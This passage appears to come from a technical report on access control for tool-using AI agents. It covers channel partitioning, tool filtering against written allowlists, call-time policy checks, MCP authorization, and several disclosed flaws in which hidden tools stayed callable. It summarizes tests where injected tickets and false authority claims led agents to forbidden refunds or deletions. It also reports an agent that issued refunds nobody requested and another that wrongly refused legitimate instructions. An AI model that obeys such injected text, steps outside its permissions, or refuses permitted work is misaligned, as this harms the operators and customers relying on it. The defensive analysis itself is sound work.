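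To test the ranking, Li and colleagues falsified the messages on one channel at a time and counted the tasks whose results changed from right to wrong. They used open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters. In a simulated customer-service system with five roles, the most vulnerable 20% of channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. The 10% that MESA ranked highest accounted for 33.9%, compared with 15.5% for channels picked at random.

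The ranking is meant to show which channels are worth monitoring. A detector on the top fifth of channels prevented 32.2% of attacks, almost as many as the 34.0% prevented by a detector on every channel. About two thirds of attacks succeeded even with every channel monitored, which is a good argument for closing unneeded channels instead of monitoring them. The removal test could help an administrator find channels to close, although Li and colleagues do not use it that way. The sample of tasks would have to include rare but legitimate ones, because a channel that none of the 20 tasks in the customer-service experiment needed might still be essential once a month.

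Closing channels can also make the remaining ones more dangerous. In the customer-service tests, attacks that falsified one channel succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents formed a chain and about 10% when every agent could message every other. In a dense network, agents can compare a false message with information from elsewhere. If a partition leaves the billing agent with only one source for a customer's purchase history, it can't make that comparison. These results do not show that open networks are safer overall, because the fully connected system had 20 channels to attack while the chain had 4, and the experiment mostly measured wrong decisions rather than access to forbidden tools.

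### Requests over allowed channels and shared storage

Channel partitioning limits which agents can message each other, but it doesn't limit what they can request. The shop's support agent must be able to message billing to handle disputed charges, and the broker's topic rules let through both routine questions and a refund request planted in a ticket. The payment server must therefore still authorize or reject the refund. Support might also still be able to reach admin through billing, since both steps are permitted.

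Agents can pass information to each other without sending a message. Li and colleagues note that tool outputs and memory retrieval carry security-relevant information outside the channels MESA ranks. Suppose the shop adds a file of customer notes, which support writes after each ticket and admin reads before it closes an account. The broker has no channel from support to admin and will never log a message between them, but text from a ticket can still reach admin through the notes. Admin may trust that text more in the notes than it would in a message. In the customer-service tests, false reports from the database agent did more damage than false messages from the customer-facing agent, because the other agents tended to accept database reports as fact.

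For access control, a shared file or memory is a channel from everyone who can write to it to everyone who can read it. A message broker's topic rules cannot cover the customer notes, because the notes never pass through the broker. The sidecar that Tran and colleagues propose would intercept file access and memory operations as well as messages, so one policy could cover all three.

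## What hiding a tool achieves

The shop could keep its support agent from issuing refunds by leaving `issue_refund` out of the agent's tool list, or by listing the tool and adding a rule to the prompt that forbids using it. The rule is easier to set up because it needs no change to a server or directory. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same tasks.

### A written allowlist and a filtered list

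Uppala assembled 507 tool definitions modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and tagged each with a field such as payments, analytics or identity. Each agent had permission to use tools from only one field, and each of the 200 tasks required a tool from another. Some tasks named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, and some put it after a harmless first request. In the rest, the requester claimed authority. For example, a self-described chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent refund.

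Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. Without guidance, it received between 71 and 182 tools from both fields. With a written allowlist, it received the same tools and a prompt that named the permitted ones and forbade all others. With a filtered list, a proxy (a kind of gateway) removed the other field's tools before the list reached the model. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a tool outside its field.

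| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The allowlist worked well for Llama and poorly for Qwen. On tasks that only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen chose a forbidden tool 58% of the time with the allowlist and 52% without it. Claims of authority were the most effective against Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of tasks with such claims when it had no guidance and in 22% when it had the allowlist.

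The figures for models without guidance deserve less weight than the others. Uppala's abstract presents them as rates for models instructed not to use the tools, but these models had no such instructions. Uppala also forced every model to call a tool, so a model that recognised a forbidden request could not decline it, and obeying the allowlist could mean calling an irrelevant tool. The models might have broken the allowlist less often if they could have refused.

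### Where the zero comes from

The zeros in the last column occur because the models were not offered the forbidden tools. Any model would have scored zero, and Uppala says the result holds by construction. The result is still useful because it will also hold for future models, whereas an operator has to measure the allowlist's failure rate again for each model.

Uppala's proxy filters the tool list and checks permission again when a call arrives, because a model can still name a tool that was not in its list. The experiment does not separate the effects of the filter and the call-time check. A fourth condition, with the full list visible and only the call-time check active, would also have let no forbidden call through, and it would have shown how many forbidden calls the filter keeps the model from attempting.

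Both checks rely on the same tags. If somebody mistakenly tagged a refund tool as analytics, the proxy would show it to analytics agents and then approve their calls to it. Uppala also excludes cases where an agent passes work to another agent with broader permissions, as the shop's support agent might do to get a refund through billing.

### Ordinary requests

In a separate test, Uppala let the models choose whether to call a tool. Each model received 140 legitimate requests that its permitted tools could satisfy and 100 requests that they could not, for which the best response is usually to call no tool.

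| Model | Legitimate requests completed: no guidance | Written allowlist | Filtered list | Impossible requests with no tool call: written allowlist | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 13% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% | 35% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% | 99% | 99% |

Compared with no guidance, filtering improved Llama's performance on legitimate work, lowered Qwen's by about 11 points and barely affected Haiku's. The proxy refused no authorized calls, so Qwen's drop must come from how it chose within the shorter list. Filtering made both small models more likely to call no tool when a request was impossible, but Llama still called one 71% of the time. Those calls were all permitted, but they could still be harmful. For example, a support agent with no refund tool could use `reply_to_customer` to promise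 a refund that nobody has approved.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are small, and newer models have superseded all three, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Written rules and newer models

Recent models follow a plain prohibition much better, at least when nobody tries to talk them out of it. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), two versions of GPT-5.6 completed 840 runs of office tasks without using a forbidden tool. In 30 of those runs, the agent read in a tool result, while an item was still unfinished, that using the forbidden tool would count towards its target. It set the item aside every time. The tasks were routine, so the result does not show how these models would respond to a hostile ticket.

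A general instruction to use as little power as possible is less reliable. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 544 scenarios, each with six tools. Any of the six could do the job, but three had far more power than it needed, such as writing directly to a staff database. The first call to each of the other three failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have succeeded.

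A least-privilege instruction in the prompt reduced the share of scenarios in which GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool from 16.0% to 4.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share fell from 7.9% to 2.0%, and for Kimi K2.5 only from 87.3% to 69.1%. Also labelling each tool with its privilege level lowered the share to 2.4% for GPT-5.2 and 57.0% for Kimi, but no model reached zero. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), which introduced the scenarios, likewise found that prompts helped only to a limited extent once tools began to fail. The models were allowed to use all six tools, so they were making poor choices rather than breaking a rule. A filter would have removed the powerful tools if an administrator had known in advance that the task did not need them.

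How tightly the list fits the task also matters. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on harmless requests that involved private data, such as a customer asking for a bank balance. Without intervention, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as the request required. A written list of exactly the required tools removed the excess on average, and the models still called 95% of the tools they needed. When the list allowed a few extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to their number.

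Few administrators can write an exact list of tools for every request. A role-based filter is looser, because it shows the billing agent all of billing's tools, including `issue_refund`, even when a customer only wants to know what a charge was for. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes narrowing the list for each request, so that a request for a summary would expose only tools that read or transform data. The policy for a request can only remove tools from those the agent's standing permissions allow. If the software misidentifies what the user wants, the agent may lack a tool it needs, but it cannot gain one outside those permissions.

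### Skilder's role-by-role discovery

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that an agent opens in steps. The researchers work for Skilder, which sells the product, and ran the tests on a simulated authorization layer with made-up customer data, not on the live product.

A Skilder agent starts with four general tools and a catalogue of roles, such as Tier 1 Support or Billing Admin. It picks a role and calls `learn`, which returns that role's instructions and tool definitions. It uses those tools through `call_tool`, which rejects any tool outside the roles learned so far. The agent can learn more roles during a task, but only from the catalogue, which the system fixes when the session starts.

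The fixed catalogue provides the security in this design. The agent decides when to learn a role, so someone who can persuade it to use a tool can probably persuade it to learn the role first. Learning roles in steps mainly keeps the context short and leaves a record of which roles the agent learned.

In the social-engineering scenario, a user makes a normal support request, then claims that a manager has verbally approved deleting some users and says the deletion is urgent. Stettler and colleagues ran six models ten times in each set-up. A run counted as safe if the agent deleted no users and either refused or escalated the request.

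| Set-up | Safe runs | Runs with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool in a flat list | 58.3% | 23 of 60 |
| Several specialist agents, including an admin agent | 95.0% | 3 of 60 |
| Several specialist agents, with the admin agent removed | 100% | 0 of 60 |
| Skilder, with a support-only catalogue | 100% | 0 of 60 |

The last two rows tie, which suggests that removing the admin role made the difference and that Skilder's method of removing it was not essential. The comparison with the flat list also favors the filters, because the flat-list agent was not clearly told its role and had only a general prompt and hints in the tool descriptions. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 were safe in all ten flat-list runs, while GPT-5.5 was safe in four, Gemma 4 in one and Ministral 3 in none. With the full set of specialists, the coordinating agent passed the request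 to the admin agent in half the runs, and safety then depended mostly on whether the admin agent refused.

A filter of this kind shows or hides whole tools. In another scenario, a customer asked for a $1,200 refund from a support agent with a $500 limit. The refund tool had to stay visible, so only a check on the amount could enforce the limit. Skilder's simulated layer let no refund above $500 through, but in nine of 60 runs the agent issued a $500 refund that nobody had requested.

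Some models struggled with the extra steps. On four kinds of ordinary support task, agents using Skilder succeeded in 198 of 240 runs, compared with 229 for agents with a flat list. Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.5 each failed at most one run with either setup. Most of the gap came from Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, which often failed to learn a role or to call its tools correctly. When a request needed two roles, GPT-5.5 succeeded in seven of ten runs with Skilder, compared with all ten with the flat list. Opus 4.7 failed three refund runs because it mistook the role's legitimate instructions for a prompt injection, and it told the customer so.

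### Whether an agent should know about tools its user may not use

*Fine-Grained Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, a blog post for developers, argues that if a user may not use a tool, "the agent shouldn't know the tool exists". It recommends that ordinary code read the user's permissions before the agent starts and build the agent with exactly the tools they allow. Checks when the agent calls a tool then handle finer conditions, such as whether an expense is within a manager's approval limit. According to the post, refusing a forbidden tool at call time "is not a substitute" for hiding it, because the agent can still reason about the tool and try to use it, and injected text can push it to do so.

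Tools don't have to be hidden to prevent forbidden calls. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) left the tools visible to five Qwen models on a customer-service benchmark and checked every call against a formal policy. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something without the check, and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% without the check to 68.9% when the agent learned only that its call had not gone through. When the refusal also explained which rule the call had broken, success was 70.9%, which was not statistically significantly different from the rate without the check.

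Stettler and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested a gateway, a rival to their own product, Skilder. In one scenario, company policy required an agent to offer two other remedies before a refund. Agents with a flat list of tools and no check paid the refund too early in 9 of 30 runs. With a gateway that enforced the order, no early refund went through, and 27 of 30 runs succeeded, compared with 24 for Skilder with the same rule. This differs slightly from the blog post's case because the agents were allowed to use the refund tool after offering the other remedies, but the gateway would refuse a wholly forbidden tool in the same way.

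Agents are more likely to try a tool they can see, and refusing those calls creates extra work. In *AgentLTL* (2026), when a model made a call that broke a procedure, software blocked it and warned the model. Even for the kind of rule they resisted most, the models repeated the blocked call only about 4% of the time. But blocking with a warning still added around six tool calls for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ten for Gemma 4. Hiding a tool avoids most of that wasted work.

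The post compares the two layers to a web application that hides the "approve" button from employees and also checks permission on its server. The comparison undercuts the post's ranking of the two, because anyone can send the server a request without pressing the button, and only the server's check stops it. The post's own sample code looks up the user's role again on every call. *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, divides the work between the layers better. It lets the host shorten the list of tools the model sees, but enforces the limits with a permission check on each proposed call. Some products have shortened the list and left out that check.

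Hiding a tool is worthwhile because it can help the agent make fewer wrong choices, shortens the context, and discloses less.

### Fewer wrong choices

Models choose tools less accurately from long lists. In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash found the right tool 98.4% of the time among 10 tools and about 88% of the time among 100, and accuracy fell by a similar amount for two other models of that generation. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports a drop of 10 to 16 points over the same range. Zhang and colleagues found that unnecessary calls increased as the number of visible tools rose from 4 to 24, then levelled off. Cutting a list from 48 tools to 24 might therefore make little difference to unnecessary calls, while cutting it from 24 to 4 could reduce them considerably.

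A short list of tools helps only if it contains the ones the agent needs. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested four models on 102 tasks with a library of 100 tools. The models completed 83% of tasks when all 100 tools were visible. They completed 72% when shown only the ten tools whose descriptions best matched the request by keyword, and 61% when shown only the top five. Keyword matching selected tools that sounded relevant but sometimes missed the one the agent needed next.

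Babu and Iyer's own filter reached 99%. It uses a record of what information each tool needs and produces. To move a dentist's appointment, for example, the agent needs the appointment's identifier, which only the search tool supplies. The filter therefore shows only `search_events` until the agent has the identifier, then only `update_event`. With one tool visible, the model has little left to get wrong, so the filter was in effect choosing the tool. The tasks were also synthetic, with accurate records for every tool. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools visible, while the older Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 48% to 94%, so stronger models may have less to gain.

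Access filters select tools by permission rather than usefulness. Hiding `delete_account` from the support agent prevents one possible mistake, but if the agent is permitted to use 80 tools, it still has a long list to choose from.

### Shorter context

Hiding tools saves a lot of context. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reports that with 200 tools, standard MCP needs about 47,000 tokens of tool definitions on every turn, and that with 2,000 tools the definitions no longer fit in the context of the model tested. A written allowlist uses even more context, because the model has to read the permitted names as well as the full list. Uppala estimates that an allowlist for 500 tools would take another 25,000 tokens per request.

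In Stettler and colleagues' test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single customer lookup in a catalogue of 225 tools used 51,330 tokens with a flat list and 9,084 with Skilder. Token use was about equal at 30 tools, and the flat list used fewer at 15. The flat list was faster at every size, taking roughly 3 to 6 seconds against Skilder's 9 to 12, because learning a role takes extra exchanges with the model. They tested each catalogue size once and without prompt caching, which would have reduced the cost of resending the flat list.

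An agent's context can be short even when its access is unrestricted. *Beyond Plain MCP* also tested "code mode", in which the model writes code to call tools instead of reading every definition first. With 2,000 tools, code mode used about 14,000 tokens per task and completed nine of ten tasks. Another arrangement showed the model a small selection of tools and fell back on the full catalogue when the right one was missing, which happened often. The fallback makes sense for saving tokens, but it would defeat a filter meant to keep tools from the agent. An administrator who sees a short list therefore needs to find out which kind of filter produced it.

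### Less disclosure

A tool definition can reveal details about an organisation, such as which payment company it uses, that it has an account-deletion tool, and what arguments that tool takes. If an outsider can get the agent to repeat its context, a call-time refusal doesn't protect this information, because the definition is already in the context. The definition can also influence the model even if the agent never calls the tool, and hiding the tool prevents this by keeping the definition out of the context. None of these experiments measured how much filtering reduces either risk, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone.

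Hiding a tool provides only modest protection. A name like `issue_refund` is easy to guess, and the agent's other tools may reveal it. Hiding the tool can also leave the agent unable to explain why it can't help. A support agent with no information about refunds may tell a customer that the shop doesn't offer them, whereas one that receives a clear refusal can say who handles them. The shop could add a line to the prompt saying that billing handles refunds, but anyone who extracts the prompt would learn that too.

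## When a hidden tool can still be called

A filtered list keeps a model from choosing a tool, but several products have relied on the same filter to keep everybody else from using the tool. It cannot do that, for reasons that fit into three premises:

1. A discovery filter changes what a lookup returns. It leaves the tool itself running as before.
2. A call needs the tool's name, suitable arguments and a route to the server, including any credential the server requires of all its callers.
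3. People and programs can learn a tool's name without a lookup.

Unless some component checks the call, anyone who knows a tool's name and has a route to it can call it, even if the filter hides it.

A tool call in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't indicate whether the caller ever received the tool in a list. The July revision removed sessions, so a server also has no built-in record of which lists it has sent. It has to determine again from the caller's credentials whether the caller may use the tool.

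An operator could try to protect hidden tools by keeping their names secret, for example by giving each tool a long random identifier. The name would then work as a credential, like the shopping-basket identifier described earlier, but a poor one, because the model reads tool names, hosts may log them, and other agents may repeat them. An operator could also make the server reachable only through a gateway that checks calls. That works, but the gateway then provides the protection, not the filter.

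### How a name becomes known

Public documentation is the simplest source of hidden tool names. The open-source project mcp-server-kubernetes lets agents manage Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across a cluster of machines. A guide in the project's repository, which the MCP directory Glama reproduces, lists the tools that the server's non-destructive mode disables, including `kubectl_delete`. The security company NeuralTrust notes that the project's README also lists the restricted names. Publishing them is reasonable because operators need to know what a restriction turns off.

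A caller may also have an old list of tools. If an employee moves to another team and loses access to a tool, their software may still have the definition it downloaded the week before.

A shared cache can give one caller a tool list meant for another. According to Aikido's *fastmcp is vulnerable to Authorization Bypass* (2026), versions 3.0.0 to 3.2.4 of FastMCP, a Python library for building MCP servers, stored responses to list and call requests in a single cache for all callers. The library did not filter cached responses again, so a caller with narrow permissions could receive responses cached for a caller with broader ones. Version 3.3.0 separates the cache by access token.

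A model can also call a hidden tool by guessing its name. The engineer's blog post *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* (tianpan.co, 2026) argues that the dangerous case is a model inventing a tool name that happens to exist, since developers tend to choose from a small set of names.

In a multi-agent system, agents can learn the names of hidden tools from each other's routine messages. If the shop's billing agent replies to the support agent that it "ran `issue_refund` for $40", the tool's name is now in the support agent's context, although it has never been on that agent's tool list.

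### No check at the call: mcp-server-kubernetes

Operators of mcp-server-kubernetes could restrict it to read-only tools, non-destructive tools, or a list of tools they specified. The documentation described all three settings as access controls.

The project's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *MCP Server Kubernetes* (2026), calls the access control "effectively cosmetic". The function that answered `tools/list` applied the restrictions, but the function that answered `tools/call` looked up the requested tool by name and ran it without applying them. Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security, who discovered the flaw, found that a deletion tool was missing from the list in all three modes but still worked when called.

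Any client that could reach the server over the network could therefore use every tool, including those that delete resources or run commands inside a running application. The server could require a token, but the token only controlled who could connect, so a client restricted to reading could present a valid token and then delete resources.

The server acts on the cluster through a Kubernetes account, and Kubernetes itself still enforced that account's permissions. An operator who had given the server a read-only account risked much less damage than one who had given it full administrative rights, a setup the advisory describes as common in development and staging systems.

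Version 3.6.0 fixes the flaw by applying the list's filter at the start of the call function and returning an error for any tool outside the allowed set. MITRE's *mcp-server-kubernetes Affected By Tool Access Control Bypass* (2026), the official record of the flaw (CVE-2026-46519), gives it a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The record includes a note from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists a proof of concept but no active exploitation as of June 11.

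It is easy to hide a tool from a client's list and forget to block calls to it. The mistake is hard to notice because a well-behaved client calls only the tools on its list, so the restriction appears to work in normal use. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a gateway that avoids this problem by using the same function to list tools and to check calls. The agent's software builds the model's catalogue once per run, but the gateway works out the caller's permitted tools again on every call and refuses calls to any others. The list and the check therefore follow the same rules, although an error in the permissions file will affect both.

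### A check made too early: OpenClaw

OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, applied its policy filter before it had finished assembling an agent's tools. According to the project's advisory in OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), the filter processed the core tools, but the software could then add bundled tools from MCP and LSP sources without filtering them. LSP, the Language Server Protocol, is a standard that code editors use to get information about a program's code.

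A tool that the operator had prohibited, and would have thought was gone from reading the policy, could therefore remain available to the agent. The flaw affected explicit allow and deny lists, tools reserved for the owner, and the policies for sandboxes and subagents (helper agents that another agent starts). The prohibited tool was in the agent's working set, so the model could choose it like any other tool, without anyone needing to learn a secret name.

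The consequences were milder than in the Kubernetes case. The flaw mattered only if the operator had set up a bundled source and had a policy that should have blocked one of that source's tools. The advisory describes a local bypass of agent policy, not a way for an outsider to take over the system, and rates the flaw 4.8 out of 10. Tenable's *CVE-2026-44998* (2026) lists scores of 5.4 and 2.3 under two versions of the same rating system.

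Version 2026.4.20 closes the gap by running the bundled tools through a final policy check before merging them into the agent's set. The check still applies to the set and not to each call, so any code that adds tools after it could bring the problem back. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), an advisory from July, reports a later, related flaw in which OpenClaw could skip the denylist intended for a bundled MCP entry point when a caller started a session through it.

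### A check on one entrance only: Obot

Obot is a platform where a company can register MCP servers and give employees access to them through a gateway. Administrators write rules that assign each server to certain groups. Obot's advisory gives the example of a server that is connected to a personnel system and meant for two human-resources employees.

Obot's web interface applied the rule and hid the server from everyone else, but the gateway did not enforce it. Any signed-in user who had the server's identifier could connect and call its tools, according to GitLab's *Obot has an authorization bypass in /mcp-connect/{id}* (2026), which lists the severity as 9.6 out of 10. Because Obot held the credentials for the personnel system, the call ran with the platform's authority. This made Obot a confused deputy, and the possible damage extended to everything its stored credentials could reach.

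According to the fuller text of the advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Obot has an authorization bypass in /mcp-connect/{id}*, Obot correctly determined the user's access when the user logged in to connect to a server. However, a separate authorization component, meant for the web interface, wrongly granted access to the gateway regardless of the login check's result. Obot fixed the flaw in version 0.21.1.

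Corgea's advisory *mcp-memory-service* describes a plainer case of the same kind, in software that stores memories for agents. The software's ordinary web interface required write permission to store or delete a memory, but its MCP interface let clients with read-only permission do both. Checks can also vary between tools on the same interface. Grackle, a system for running several agents, relied on each tool to check whether the calling agent could act on a given task, but several tools that change data lacked this check. According to GitLab's *Grackle* (2026), the software behind those tools didn't check either, so nothing else would have stopped the call.

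### What an administrator would have noticed

An administrator could have caught the OpenClaw flaw by comparing each agent's tool list with the written policy, because the prohibited tool was on the list. That comparison would have missed the flaws in mcp-server-kubernetes and Obot, which had correct lists but handled calls incorrectly.

To catch the flaws in mcp-memory-service and Obot, a tester has to attempt a forbidden call with a restricted account and confirm that the software refuses it. The mcp-memory-service advisory recommends automated tests to check that such requests are refused before they reach storage. For Obot, the tests would have had to cover the gateway as well as the web interface.

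The repairs also differ. The Kubernetes project had to add a missing check, and OpenClaw had to run a check after the last tools were added. Obot already had a correct check and had to stop another component from overriding it. Adding a rule to the discovery filter would not have fixed any of the three flaws.

### Lists that outlive a permission

A caller can have an outdated list even when all the software works as designed. With the five-minute validity period mentioned earlier, billing's host could keep offering `issue_refund` for up to five minutes after the shop withdrew the permission.

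It can take longer than that. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes the validity period as a hint and lets a client keep using an expired list if it cannot fetch a new one, for instance if the server is down. The project's own Python library, however, never uses an expired list and keeps no list for more than 24 hours, even if the server sets a longer period, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. But if a user logs in again under a different identity, the cache does not switch to the new identity, so the developer has to create a new client.

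Change notices help only if clients receive them and act on them. In *TTL for List Results*, the proposal that introduced the validity period, McCaffrey (2026) explains that many clients and servers have trouble keeping open the long-lived connections that notices require. The post on tianpan.co describes servers that announce support for notices but never send any, and clients that ignore the notices they get.

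McCaffrey considers the security risk of an overly long validity period minimal, since clients can ignore the period and fetch a new list sooner. This is convincing for a client that wants an up-to-date list, but a caller who has just lost access has no reason to refresh it. The risk is therefore low only if the server checks each call, which the specification requires. The `cacheScope` field, which the Python documentation calls "a label, not a lock", marks whether different users may share a cached list, and the specification warns servers not to rely on it alone.

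If the server checks permission when a tool is called, an agent using an outdated tool list will only have its call refused. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents with and without such a check. In simulated retail tasks, the researchers withdrew an account's permission immediately before the agent made its first change. Without a check at that point, models from the GPT, Gemma, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet families each made unauthorized changes in all three of their runs, and the benchmark gave them full credit. In a protected version that checked authority when a change was about to take effect, no change with revoked permission went through.

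The samples are tiny, but the same four models made none of the revoked changes in another of the paper's conditions, where they learned of the withdrawal from a status query before acting. The failures therefore seem to reflect missing information rather than defiance, and a better-behaved model would not have prevented them.

Old permissions can also survive in an agent's memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) gave agents a memory containing both a withdrawn policy that permitted a dangerous action and the current policy that forbade it. In 62 runs, the first agent acted unsafely and recorded its decision in a journal. A second agent, asked an ordinary question about operations, repeated the decision in 42 of those runs. The journal alone was enough to cause this, even if the second agent did not retrieve the withdrawn policy. Filtering what the second agent retrieved reduced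 the number to 13. Deleting an old policy may therefore leave behind decisions based on it, but a check against current permissions works the same way whatever the agent remembers.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this family of failures "checked once, trusted forever". The survey includes add-on packages in the family because software may verify a package's signature at installation and then rely on that result every time the package runs.

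### Whether a model can choose what it cannot see

A developer might object that none of this matters if the only caller is a language model, because a model cannot choose a tool it has never been shown. This is largely true, and Uppala's filtered models never chose a forbidden tool. If one person runs one agent and no other program can reach the server, a filter may prevent most of the mistakes that person is worried about.

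The objection applies only when the model selects the tool, but other programs can often reach the same server. A user of Archestra, a platform with an MCP gateway, marked a tool as "Blocked" and found that it still ran when called through the gateway. Archestra replied that its policies applied only to connections through its model proxy or its own agent. The setting therefore restricted the model but not a client that called the tool directly, though an administrator would expect "Blocked" to stop both. Archestra may have changed this since.

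Even a model can name a tool it has not been shown, if the name turns up in a ticket or in a message from another agent. What happens next depends on the host. A host that looks up every tool in its registry will find no entry and have nowhere to send the call. The protection is weaker if the host forwards names without looking them up, or if the model has a general-purpose tool that accepts another tool's name as an argument. (The model may also be able to get the same effect without the hidden tool, for example by asking another agent.)

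*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a firmer rule, under which the host keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server and checks every call against it, regardless of what the server advertises. If injected text leads the model to request any other tool, the host refuses before sending a message over the network. The host also rechecks the server's clearance at each call, so a connection does not stay approved indefinitely.

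This is a sound defence for calls that pass through that host. A script with the same credentials can bypass the host by contacting the server directly, so the server, or a gateway that every client must use, still has to check calls itself.

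## Permission checks at the moment of the call

Most of the servers in the last section needed a check on each call. The protection depends on what the check compares. A gateway that checks only a tool's name will stop the support agent from calling `issue_refund`, but it will let the billing agent issue refunds of any amount.

### One refund through a gateway

Suppose the invented shop lets its billing agent refund up to $500 without involving a person. Maya, who works in accounts, asks the agent to settle a disputed invoice, and the agent's model proposes a refund of $1,200. The host sends the gateway this call:

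```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "invoice_id": "inv-2041", "amount_cents": 120000 }
  }
}
```

The request carries an access token, a signed credential that identifies the agent and, in this example, the person it acts for. The gateway checks the token's signature, issuer, expiry time and intended recipient before relying on these identities, which the model does not supply.

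The gateway, which is the enforcement point, then sends a description of the call to a policy decision point, which evaluates the policy. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), the description includes the organisation, the caller's role and identity, the tool, its arguments, any target such as a web address, and a few counts of recent calls. For Maya's request, the decision point looks up the rules for the billing role, finds that the role may call `issue_refund`, and compares 120,000 cents with the limit of 50,000.

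The decision point in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) can allow a call, deny it, or require a person's approval. Depending on the shop's policy, the gateway either refuses the $1,200 refund or holds it until a manager decides. The system also writes an audit record with the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version, and an identifier that links the record to the request. If a bad refund gets through, the record shows whether a rule failed to match or nobody had written one.

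When several rules apply to a call, the outcome can depend on the order in which they are checked. *Agentao* first denies anything that breaks a built-in safety rule, then anything that would change data while the agent is in read-only mode, then anything on the current run's deny list. It checks the host's own rules after those, so a host rule that allows a call cannot override an earlier denial.

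The enforcement point can also be in a client library instead of a gateway. *No Decision Without a Record* studies a library that wraps each tool function so that every call goes to the decision point first. Such a library is easy to add to an existing agent, but it covers only the calls that go through it. The next section discusses calls that bypass it.

### What a rule about the tool's name misses

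A gateway can enforce a rule about a tool's name by reading only the request's headers. The refund amount is in the body, so the gateway must also read the arguments to enforce the $500 limit. Otherwise, it can only allow all of billing's refunds or block them all.

A $40 refund on the wrong customer's invoice would pass the amount check because it is well under the limit. The policy should therefore also check that the invoice belongs to the customer who opened the ticket. It should take both the invoice's owner and the ticket's customer from the shop's records, because the model chose the invoice number and may have chosen the wrong one.

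A limit on each call does not limit the total. If the limit allows a $400 refund, three such refunds on the same invoice all pass and together pay out $1,200. The sample policy in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* allows at most three calls a minute and treats three identical calls within five minutes as a loop. Those rules would slow the refunds, but only a running total for the invoice would stop them.

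Keeping that total is difficult when a refund request times out, because the payment may or may not have gone through, and repeating it could pay the customer twice. Zhou and Zhang describe the usual remedy, which is to reserve the amount before the call and reuse the same identifier on every retry so that the payment service can detect a repeat. They warn that an agent, unlike an ordinary program, may respond to a timeout by changing the amount, splitting the request or picking another tool, and then the identifier no longer matches.

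None of these rules settles whether the customer deserves the money, as the unrequested $500 refunds in Stettler and colleagues' tests showed.

### What MCP's authorization rules cover

MCP's authorization rules mostly establish whether a caller holds a valid credential for a server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* makes support for them optional and applies them at the transport level, to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment.

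The rules build on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets a person authorize one program to use another on their behalf without sharing a password. If a client calls a protected server without a token, the server returns status 401, and the client finds the authorization server for that server. The user approves the request in a browser, and the client receives an access token. The client must specify which MCP server the token is for and include the token in every HTTP request. The MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other server, so a malicious server that receives a token cannot use it to access the shop's payment server.

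A token carries scopes, such as `refunds:write`. When a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server should refuse the call with status 403 and name the scopes required. A client acting for a user should then use step-up authorization, which means requesting a new token with those scopes and retrying the call a few times at most.

Olivier (2026), in *MCP authorization standards*, gives three reasons why scopes cannot determine whether a particular call should run. The token goes to the agent and has no standard place to record which person the agent is serving. Scopes describe broad categories, so a rule for each record would require thousands of them. The authorization server also fixes the scopes before the call's arguments exist. Olivier's company, Cerbos, sells a policy engine to fill this gap, but the argument about thousands of scopes is still convincing because defining one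 for every invoice would be impractical.

The argument about timing needs qualifying, because MCP lets a server determine the required scopes from a call's arguments. The payment server could require `refunds:large` for any refund above $500, so a refund over the limit would trigger a step-up request. But the new token would then cover every large refund until it expired, not only the one Maya intended. Step-up also makes tokens broader over time, since the client should request its earlier scopes along with the new ones.

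The July revision did not address this gap. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six refinements, including stricter checks on which authorization server sent a response, and finds no fundamentally new authorization concepts among them.

### The AuthZEN profile

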